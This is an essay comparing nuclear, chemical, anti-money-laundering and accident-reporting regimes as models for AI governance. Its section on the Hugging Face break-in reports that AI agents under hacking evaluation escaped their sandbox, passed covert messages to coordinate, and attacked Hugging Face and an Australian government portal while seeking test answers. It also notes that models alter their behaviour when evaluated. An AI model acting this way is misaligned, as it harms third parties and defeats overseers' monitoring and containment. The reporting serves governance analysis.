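The Additional Protocol also provides for "managed access", which lets a government cover equipment or restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, provided the inspectors can still answer their question about undeclared material. This is meant to raise the chance of detection while revealing less about everything else, as in the second row of the table above.

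An international inspectorate is supposed to protect a state's other secrets by reporting only on compliance, but this works only if the state believes that nobody else is using the inspectorate for their own ends. Saddam Hussein had good reason to fear inspectors, since the CIA had penetrated earlier teams and was helping his opponents plan a coup. Between 1991 and 2003 Iraq obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that protected him, which had also hidden Iraq's weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended those programmes by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence that they continued.

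Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the United States would not have invaded in 2003. They are too confident, because the American government also wanted to remove Saddam. The case also departs from their model, in which each state understands what the other stands to gain and lose. But the American government largely failed to see why Iraq was afraid.

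### Who accepts the Additional Protocol

More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force, but many of them have little or no nuclear industry and so have little to reveal. Acceptance by countries with large civil programmes is better evidence of willingness to be inspected. Japan brought its protocol into force in 1999, Canada in 2000, and South Korea and the members of the European Union in 2004. South Korea then admitted, in the wider declarations the protocol requires, that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium four years earlier, which the older system had missed.

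Most of these countries are close American allies. Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) that governments well integrated into the American-led order needed less persuasion than others to join such agreements. Suppliers also reward acceptance. Since 2005, Australia, one of the largest uranium exporters, has required customers without nuclear weapons to accept the protocol. The United Arab Emirates accepted it as part of a nuclear agreement with the United States in 2009, before building its first reactors.

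The countries that refuse give different reasons. Brazil says the nuclear powers should first do more to disarm, and it wants to protect its enrichment technology and its plans for a nuclear submarine. Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's plants through a joint agency since 1991 and consider this sufficient. Egypt will not take on new duties while Israel remains outside the NPT. These objections concern fairness as well as secrecy, so better-designed inspections would not resolve all of them.

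Iran's objections are closer to Iraq's. Iran applied the protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal. Coe and Vaynman describe the deal's monitoring as comprehensive at civil plants but absent from the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They consider this omission sensible because visits to the bases could have given the United States targets for a later attack. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the IAEA had inspected, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. Nobody has shown publicly that inspection data helped the attackers, but other governments in dispute with a stronger power may well conclude that inspection is dangerous.

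### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" became common after OpenAI's leaders suggested something similar in 2023. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, or cite the Baruch Plan as evidence that governments once took radical proposals seriously. These works do not treat the nuclear system as a template. Hatz argues that the comparison can serve these purposes even though the technologies differ. That is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show whether an agency like the IAEA could oversee AI.

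Critics point out that nuclear inspectors track a scarce physical material, whereas AI is software with uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead its development, progress is faster, and governments disagree about the danger in a way they did not after Hiroshima. Supporters reply that inspectors could track the chips used to train AI. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and controlling them does not control a trained model that someone has already copied.

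*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) shows how serious the copying problem is. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and smaller versions run on ordinary computers. Researchers have removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Gomes still thinks AI will probably need an international body with a role like the IAEA's, supported by security features in the chips. Such a body might keep track of large data centres, but recovering a dangerous model would be much harder for it than accounting for plutonium is for the IAEA.

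Testing the models raises a further difficulty that inspectors do not face when weighing plutonium. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect that someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour.

The political objection is at least as important as the technical ones. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, observe that the IAEA's intrusive inspections apply mainly to regional powers and that great powers have not submitted to anything similar. They also find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The United States and the Soviet Union did, however, inspect each other's missile sites. Under the START I treaty, according to Wasil and colleagues, each side could keep inspectors at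 certain facilities around the clock. But these inspections were reciprocal and covered weapons that both sides already had in large numbers, and Russia halted the last of the inspections in 2022.

Under the NPT, most members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons they did not have, while the countries that wrote the treaty kept their arsenals. An agreement to stop dangerous AI from spreading could follow that pattern, with the leading states offering access to chips and models in return for inspection. An agreement to slow frontier AI would have to restrain the United States and China, which is closer to what Baruch and Gromyko failed to negotiate. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further spread. They see no similar shared understanding between the major AI powers.

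Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest reconsidering an international monopoly for AI, partly because it would need less intrusive monitoring than checking many national projects. The Acheson–Lilienthal report made the same argument for atomic energy. The argument was technically sound in 1946 too, but rivals also have to trust whoever runs the common project.

Nuclear inspection also developed slowly. Eleven years passed between Baruch's speech and the founding of the IAEA, another thirteen before the NPT took effect, and twenty-seven more before the Additional Protocol corrected the weakness that Iraq had exploited. Governments had that much time partly because bomb material is difficult to make. Several critics in Hatz's review doubt that governments will have as long with AI.

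## Chemical weapons and money laundering: joining to keep access to markets

The nuclear treaty rewarded its members with access to civil technology, while two other arrangements relied more on what outsiders would lose. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls, and banks often become wary of doing business there. In December 2026 Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, proposed an AI standards body that would work much like FATF.

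### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. Its members, now more than 190 states, may not develop, make, store or use chemical weapons, and those that had stockpiles had to destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an agency in The Hague, checks that they comply.

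Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into inks and dyes but can also be used to make mustard gas, so inspectors have to visit private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with different rules on inspection and trade.

| Chemicals | Routine inspection | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|
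| Schedule 1: nerve agents, mustard gas and others with almost no commercial use | Regular visits to the few sites allowed to make small amounts | Banned from 1997 |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with limited commercial use, such as thiodiglycol | 48 hours' notice, up to 96 hours on site | Banned from 2000 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | 120 hours' notice, up to 24 hours on site | Allowed if the importing government certifies a peaceful use |

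Companies that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical declare it through their governments, and OPCW inspectors visit a selection of plants to check. They make about 240 visits in a typical year, including some to plants that make no listed chemicals but might be able to.

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. If a member suspects cheating elsewhere, it can request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, so a few allies of the suspected state can't block it.

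The negotiators balanced this power with managed access, which the IAEA's Additional Protocol also allows. The inspected state can, for example, switch off computers and insist that chemical tests report only whether a listed chemical is present. It can also let inspectors pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If one of a site's 20 buildings hides illegal work, inspectors who enter five at random have a one in four chance of finding it. A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

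### Why American chemical companies wanted the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the largest American producers, advised the negotiators on inspection and became one of the treaty's main supporters in Washington. Its members wanted to protect their image, since Iraq had made its chemical weapons in the 1980s partly with materials from Western companies. They also had customers abroad, and the association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out of the treaty.

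A lobby produced this figure, which was only about 1% of the industry's roughly $60 billion in exports. But joining would only require most companies to fill in short forms, and managed access protected the secrets of those that received inspectors.

The threat to exports was real because the treaty could start without the United States. It was due to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, and Hungary became the 65th country to ratify it in October 1996. From then on, the Senate could not stop the treaty and could only decide whether the United States, and so its companies, would be part of it. The United States had itself pushed for the trade restrictions to pressure other countries.

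The United States also had little military reason to stay out. A 1985 law had already ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised to destroy the rest under the treaty. In terms of the participation condition, the country would give up almost no lead by joining, so a modest economic gain could be enough to make joining worthwhile.

### The Senate's price

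Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition. He and several former defence secretaries argued that the most dangerous countries would stay out or cheat, and that foreign inspectors would learn American secrets. On 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, seven votes more than the required two-thirds. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted in favour.

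The treaty does not allow reservations to its articles, so the Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval. One forbids sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories. Another requires a search warrant if the owner of a site refuses entry. Senators struck out five others, including one that would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify.

Congress went further in 1998, when it passed the law that put the treaty into effect at home. The law lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. American companies received their first routine inspections only in 2000, three years after the treaty took effect.

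Nobody has tested the president's power against a challenge inspection, because no member requested one in the treaty's first 28 years. A government that suspects cheating may not want to reveal how it knows. The suspect may also have five days to clean up, because it learns of the inspection at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. If the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would look foolish and the suspect innocent.

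The American vote is good evidence that a trade penalty can help bring in a powerful state that no longer wants the weapon. The penalty did much less to persuade states that still wanted chemical weapons. Egypt and North Korea never signed, and Israel signed but has not ratified. Syria joined only in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again.

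Equal treatment may have mattered as much as trade for some members. The chemical treaty allows no member to keep its weapons. India, which had rejected the nuclear treaty as discriminatory, ratified the chemical one and declared a stockpile it had kept secret.

### Standards without a treaty

FATF has no treaty. The leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, created it in a short paragraph of their 1989 summit declaration. Its first task was to fight the laundering of drug money, which means hiding where the money came from. The 16 founding members were the seven G7 countries, the European Commission and eight others, including Switzerland and Luxembourg. According to Trager (2026) in *Foreign Affairs*, FATF now has 40 members, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. Its Paris secretariat had only 65 people in 2022, according to *Demystifying the Financial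 Action Task Force* (Zerden 2022), a review of a book by the political scientist Julia Morse.

In 1990 FATF published 40 recommendations on what laws governments should pass and what they should require of banks. For example, banks should find out who really owns an account and report suspicious payments. FATF added rules on terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

FATF assesses countries and does not inspect banks. About once a decade, a team of experts from other governments and international bodies reviews a country's laws, then visits to see how well they work. The team grades the laws against FATF's recommendations and the results against 11 desired outcomes. The country can dispute the draft report before the members discuss it and publish a final version. Nine regional bodies extend the system to countries that are not members of FATF.

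FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on a public grey list or blacklist. Those on the grey list have agreed to a plan to fix the problems by a deadline. Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) names 22 of them as of February 2026. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that in October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco, and left Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on the blacklist. FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restricting financial transactions, but asks only for stricter checks for Myanmar.

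FATF members rejected blacklists at first and did not publish one until 2000. They redesigned the system in 2010. The 2000 list included Russia, which then passed a law against money laundering, came off the list in 2002 and joined FATF in 2003.

### How banks punish a listed country

Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. FATF says in *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) that it does not call for stricter checks on the countries concerned, but many banks apply them anyway. Trager explains that a bank that mishandles a risky customer can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to process dollar payments. Banks may therefore find it simpler to charge more for business with a grey-listed country or to stop doing it.

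When FATF lists a country, foreign banks ask that country's banks more questions and charge them more, which Morse calls unofficial market enforcement. The country's banks then press their own government to change the law. Zerden notes that Morse found banks and their associations in the Philippines and Thailand supported new legislation for this reason. A listed government also has nobody to bargain with over the penalty, because FATF did not order the banks to act.

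In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse concludes that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. To test whether markets punish listed states, Morse compared quarterly cross-border lending to countries' banks when those countries were on and off the list between 2010 and 2015. After controlling for general trends and for conditions such as growth, inflation and debt, listing was associated with a fall of about 14% in this lending.

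That estimate is fragile. Economic data were missing for many countries, which left 656 quarterly observations and only ten of the 47 listed countries. Other researchers repeated the analysis without the economic controls, which let them use 2,680 observations. They estimated a fall of less than 3%, which they could not distinguish from zero. Dropping the controls made little difference within Morse's smaller sample, so the choice of countries seems to explain most of the change.

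Newer evidence is closer to Morse's view. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) used machine learning to choose among many possible economic controls and looked for sudden changes on the dates when FATF published its lists. It found that grey-listing reduced banking and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that is $325 million to $650 million a quarter. After leaving the list, countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss.

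Some financial harm therefore seems likely, though its size is uncertain. Governments may also change their laws because they expect harm, even if none would follow. That would still count as success for FATF, but a threat that depends on reputation could weaken if more governments defied it and suffered little harm.

### Objections to the lists

Most countries that apply FATF's standards have no vote on them. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 87 countries that FATF has listed over the years and finds that listing falls disproportionately on the Global South. At the time of its count, 12 of the listed countries were in Africa, and only Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands belonged to the Global North. *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, from the Swiss security policy institute GCSP, says that member countries have politicised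 the process. But the United States does not simply choose which countries are listed. Morse found that at least 18 official American allies had been on the grey list, which included Turkey and the United Arab Emirates in 2022.

A country can also satisfy reviewers on paper without changing much in practice. About 96% of states largely or fully comply with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet when the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as suspicious customers, many banks were willing to serve them. Banks in the leading financial centres were among the worst. Zerden points out that Morse's book does not examine whether FATF's rules reduce money laundering, and Lagarda and Verastegui do not measure this either. The evidence shows that listing changes laws and perhaps flows of money, but not that it stops criminals.

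Lagarda and Verastegui find that the loss of inflows is concentrated in emerging and developing economies, where banks depend more on foreign partners. If those partners leave, sending wages home and paying for imports become harder, and some payments move to channels regulators can't see. Poor countries also find the standards harder to meet. FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries received a low rating for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. FATF then promised these countries more support but kept its standards.

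### An AI body on the same pattern

Several people have suggested FATF as a model for AI. Shlomit Wagman argued in Fortune (2026) that finance is a better comparison than nuclear weapons, because private companies develop advanced AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions.

Trager's 2026 version could start within months, through a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers. Participating countries would agree on safety standards and write them into their own laws. The body would certify the countries that met the standards and identify those that did not, but it would not send inspectors to companies.

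The standards could require governments to:

- ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure;
- make companies accept monitoring and outside safety tests;
- allow AI to develop its own successors with minimal human involvement only under strict supervision, and only if someone can stop the process.

Members could penalise countries without a certificate by refusing AI products and services whose supply chains pass through them, and by refusing to export advanced chips, cloud computing and the most capable models to them. Trager gives examples of exports that suppliers could withhold, such as Dutch lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips), German optical equipment, South Korean memory, and Japanese and Taiwanese chip-making materials. In the 2023 version, a country might have to apply such import and export rules itself to qualify for certification,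 which would make it harder for members to profit by trading with uncertified countries.

Trager argues that the body could easily tell whether a country had adopted the standards, because laws are public. It could read American laws and executive orders, for example, to learn whether the United States required companies to report AI incidents. But FATF's experience suggests that passing a law is easier than enforcing it well. A government could require safety tests and then accept poor ones. Trager also proposes collecting data from the companies that supply computing power and having leading developers share information directly. This would help, but the body would still depend on what those companies chose to disclose.

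### Could it discipline the United States or China?

A country that buys its chips and models abroad would have strong reasons to seek a certificate. The United States and China are harder cases, but Trager expects both to join, especially if their trading partners do.

The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. But American companies depend on Taiwan to manufacture most of their best chips, on South Korea for memory and on Dutch chipmaking machines with German optics. If these countries stopped supplying them, American companies would struggle to expand their capacity, although their existing chips would keep working.

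But the suppliers would also suffer. In 2024, North American customers provided about 70% of the revenue of TSMC, Taiwan's main chipmaker. The most advanced Dutch machines use a light source made in California, and chip designers around the world use American software. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also rely on the United States for defence.

An example with invented numbers shows why Washington might ignore the threat. Suppose the United States would lose 10 by meeting the standards and 50 if its supplies were cut off. It should comply if it believes the threat. But if cutting off supplies would lose the suppliers 30 through missed sales and retaliation, and American compliance is worth only 15 to them, they would be unlikely to carry out the threat, and Washington could work this out.

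FATF has never had to overcome this problem, because its power comes largely from the dollar, and the United States was a founder. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for the transparency of company ownership, but most of the country's other results were good enough to keep it off the grey list. In January 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners from 2024, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December.

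The European Commission's own money-laundering list of February 2019 included Saudi Arabia and four US territories, among them Puerto Rico. The US Treasury rejected the list, Saudi Arabia lobbied against it, and EU governments unanimously voted it down the following month. According to Zerden, Morse sees this failure as evidence of FATF's unusual expertise and legitimacy. The failure also suggests that governments hesitate to list a partner that can hurt them.

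Russia's case is similar. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine has argued for blacklisting Russia, but Мінфін's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026) reports that FATF took no further action in February 2026. Russia was still not on the blacklist in October. FATF decides by consensus, so a listing would need the consent of members that still do business with Russia.

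Import restrictions might pressure the United States more effectively than withholding chips. American AI companies want customers in Europe and Asia, and a credible risk of losing them could lead the companies to lobby for certification, as the chemical manufacturers lobbied for the treaty. But AI companies might ask Washington to retaliate instead. In June 2025, Canada dropped a digital services tax that fell mainly on American technology companies, within days of President Trump breaking off trade talks over it. The treaty also left the chemical companies' main business intact, whereas strict AI standards could delay AI companies' most valuable products.

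China has less to lose from a new threat to cut off chips, because the United States and its allies already deny it the best chips and chip-making machines. It is building replacements, and it can withhold rare earths, as it did in 2025. An offer to renew supplies in return for certification would be more attractive, but Washington would have to relax controls it imposed for military reasons. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that states driving the AI race fear dependency and strategic inferiority. A threat to cut off chips would give them another reason to build their own.

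The United States would be easier to bring in as a founder, as it was of FATF. It would then help write the standards, and other members would probably be reluctant to refuse it a certificate. The body could still stop companies from moving dangerous work to countries with weaker rules, but it would restrain American laboratories only as far as American law did.

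## Reporting accidents: Chernobyl, SARS and the US–China channel on AI

Incident notification is the lightest form of shared oversight, but reporting an accident can still harm a country by driving away tourists and customers or showing a rival what went wrong. Governments have nevertheless promised to report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, in both cases after one country had kept quiet about a disaster. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

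### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on the afternoon of 27 April but told nobody abroad. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, about 1,100 km away. Swedish officials looked for a leak in Sweden, then worked out from the wind direction that the radioactive material came from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident. That evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement a few sentences long.

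Secrecy had worked for the Soviet government before Chernobyl. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area, and the government did not admit it until 1989. But the Chernobyl fire carried radioactive material so high and far that foreign instruments detected it within about two days. The government gained very little time by staying silent, and it lost a great deal of trust.

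On 5 May the leaders of the G7 called for a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international warning system on 14 May, in his first public speech about the disaster. Experts drafted the treaty in Vienna in less than four weeks, drawing on voluntary guidelines the IAEA had published the year before. The IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later.

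The convention requires a report when radioactive material has escaped, or probably will, and may cross a border in a way that matters for safety in another state (Article 1). It gives no figure for how much radiation matters, so the state that has had the accident makes the judgement. That state must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. Under Article 5 it must then pass on what it knows about:

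- the cause of the accident and how it is likely to develop;
- the amount, composition and height of the release;
- the weather, and the results of radiation monitoring;
- the steps it is taking to protect people nearby.

The negotiators disagreed about whether to cover military accidents. The convention covers every nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those in submarines, but it leaves out nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states may report other accidents but don't have to, and the five nuclear powers declared that they would. The convention has no penalties. A state can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but members may opt out of this, and the Soviet Union did.

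The Soviet government won back some goodwill by being open about the accident, even late. In August 1986 the chemist Valery Legasov led a delegation to Vienna and gave foreign experts a long and unexpectedly frank account. But the account put most of the blame on the plant's operators. The IAEA's safety advisers largely accepted this version, then revised it in 1992 to give more weight to flaws in the reactor's design. A state that reports an accident can give its own account first, and may leave out the most embarrassing part.

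### SARS and the 24-hour rule

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China had no legal duty to report it, because the International Health Regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. On 10 February 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) received an email about a deadly illness in Guangdong and asked the Chinese government about it. The next day the health ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths.

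Officials kept understating the outbreak in Beijing until April, when a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that the city's army hospitals had far more cases than the government admitted. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's count of cases from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor. SARS reached nearly 30 countries and killed 774 people.

WHO members had been discussing new regulations since 1995, and SARS gave them a reason to finish. They adopted the International Health Regulations in May 2005, with effect from June 2007. The regulations have no fixed list of diseases. A government faced with an unusual event asks four questions:

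1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must always report even a single case of SARS, smallpox, wild polio or a new type of human influenza. The 24 hours start when the government has assessed the event, not when the first case appears, so a country that investigates slowly can report very late without breaking this rule.

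The larger change is that a government can no longer prevent the WHO from acting on an outbreak by failing to report it. Under Articles 9 and 10, the WHO may act on information from newspapers, doctors or other governments. It must ask the country concerned to verify the information, and the country has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the country refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other states when the risk justifies it.

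A small calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Let *c* be the cost of admitting an accident, *k* the extra cost if others catch the government hiding it, *g* the value of the help that a report brings, and *p* the chance that others find out anyway. Reporting costs *c* − *g*, and hiding costs *p*(*c* + *k*) on average. The government does better to report if

*p* ≥ (*c* − *g*) / (*c* + *k*)

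If *c* is 30, *k* is 20 and there is no help, the government should report once the chance of discovery reaches 60%. Help worth 10 lowers that threshold to 40%. But if other countries react so harshly that *c* doubles to 60, a government that gets no help should report only if the chance of discovery is at least 75%.

Reciprocity is probably the main reason states sign accident-reporting agreements. A government that wants to hear about its neighbours' accidents has to agree to report its own, and it signs before it knows who will have the next one.

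### How well states have kept these promises

The nuclear convention has faced few real tests. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Masson and colleagues (2019) used the measurements to trace it to the southern Urals and thought a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel was the most likely source. Russia denied that any accident had happened there. Levels in the rest of Europe were too low to harm anyone, so a government could have argued that the release did not meet the convention's threshold. No state admitted responsibility, and none faced consequences for failing to report the release.

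Chan and colleagues (2010) studied disease outbreaks that the WHO confirmed between 1996 and 2009. Over that period, outbreaks were discovered and first reported publicly steadily sooner. But the improvement began long before the new regulations took effect, so the spread of the internet may explain much of it.

The WHO used the rule on unofficial reports at the start of COVID-19. On 31 December 2019 the health authority in Wuhan posted a bulletin about cases of unexplained pneumonia. The WHO's office in China found it online, and on 1 January the WHO asked the government for details. China reported 44 cases on 3 January. But the WHO still depended on China for further information. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome days before a team in Shanghai published it on 11 January, and the government did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

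The rules also do little to protect countries that report promptly. In November 2021 South African scientists told the WHO about the variant later named Omicron. Within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa, although the WHO advised against it. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill at detecting variants. In the calculation above, such travel bans raise *c* and give other governments a reason to delay reporting.

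In June 2024 WHO members amended the regulations to create a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and to require each country to name an authority to coordinate its duties. Amendments bind every member that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected these in July 2025, a day before the deadline, saying they would give the WHO undue influence over American health policy. It left the WHO in January 2026. It objected mainly to the organisation and its wider powers, and much less to the duty to report outbreaks. A narrow agreement on notification may therefore be safer if it does not depend on a body with a broad remit.

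### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. No human had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of the agents were stuck on test questions and went looking for the answers elsewhere. They were supposed to work separately but had found a way to leave each other messages, which they used to share discoveries and divide up the work.

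Reports differ on how many agents took part. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, cites a Reuters figure of nearly 700, while other accounts mention about 1,200. OpenAI gives no total in its summary but reports that some agents read the messages and refused to join in, which explains the difference. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, which draws on OpenAI's full technical report and an investigation by the evaluator METR, reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated and around 700 of them joined the activity against Hugging Face.

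The dates matter more for a reporting duty than the number of agents does.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, without understanding the agents' part in it |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
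| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

OpenAI disclosed the break-in ten days after it happened. This was a day after the company understood what had happened, which would satisfy most reporting rules. In its first statement, OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face, on its own systems, had already detected and stopped the activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs, including an alert on 27 June. The company had software to scan its models' reasoning for trouble, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

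A company can report only what it notices, and it usually decides how much outsiders may check afterwards. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the missed warnings in May and June and the week when OpenAI discovered what its agents had done.

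The harm from OpenAI's agents also crossed a border. VOA reports that Australia later said one of the agents had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, the US and China would have had no agreed way to establish that the breach was an accident.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames this mainly on how the dialogue was staffed. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The new dialogue was therefore planned before the Hugging Face break-in, although the break-in probably made an incident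 channel seem more urgent.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Bessent then talked about an emergency hotline and reaching a common view on risks such as runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

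Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington a few days later. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*. Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The two countries also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", but the White House did not explain in the fact sheet how the channel would work.

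Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead, would not slow down and did not want to open up its work to China (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In terms of the participation condition, he was willing to exchange warnings because he did not expect this to reduce his country's lead.

Bessent described the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should protect both countries from shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. The channel was still being set up. It would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models,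 according to Report.az's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), which quotes the text of the speech.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for better coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

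Back in Washington the next day, Trump said he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

In a television interview that day, Bessent also described an understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Presidents Biden and Xi had put a narrower understanding on the record in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

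The Taiwanese newspaper behind UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had fixed the next round of their dialogue for 27 November.

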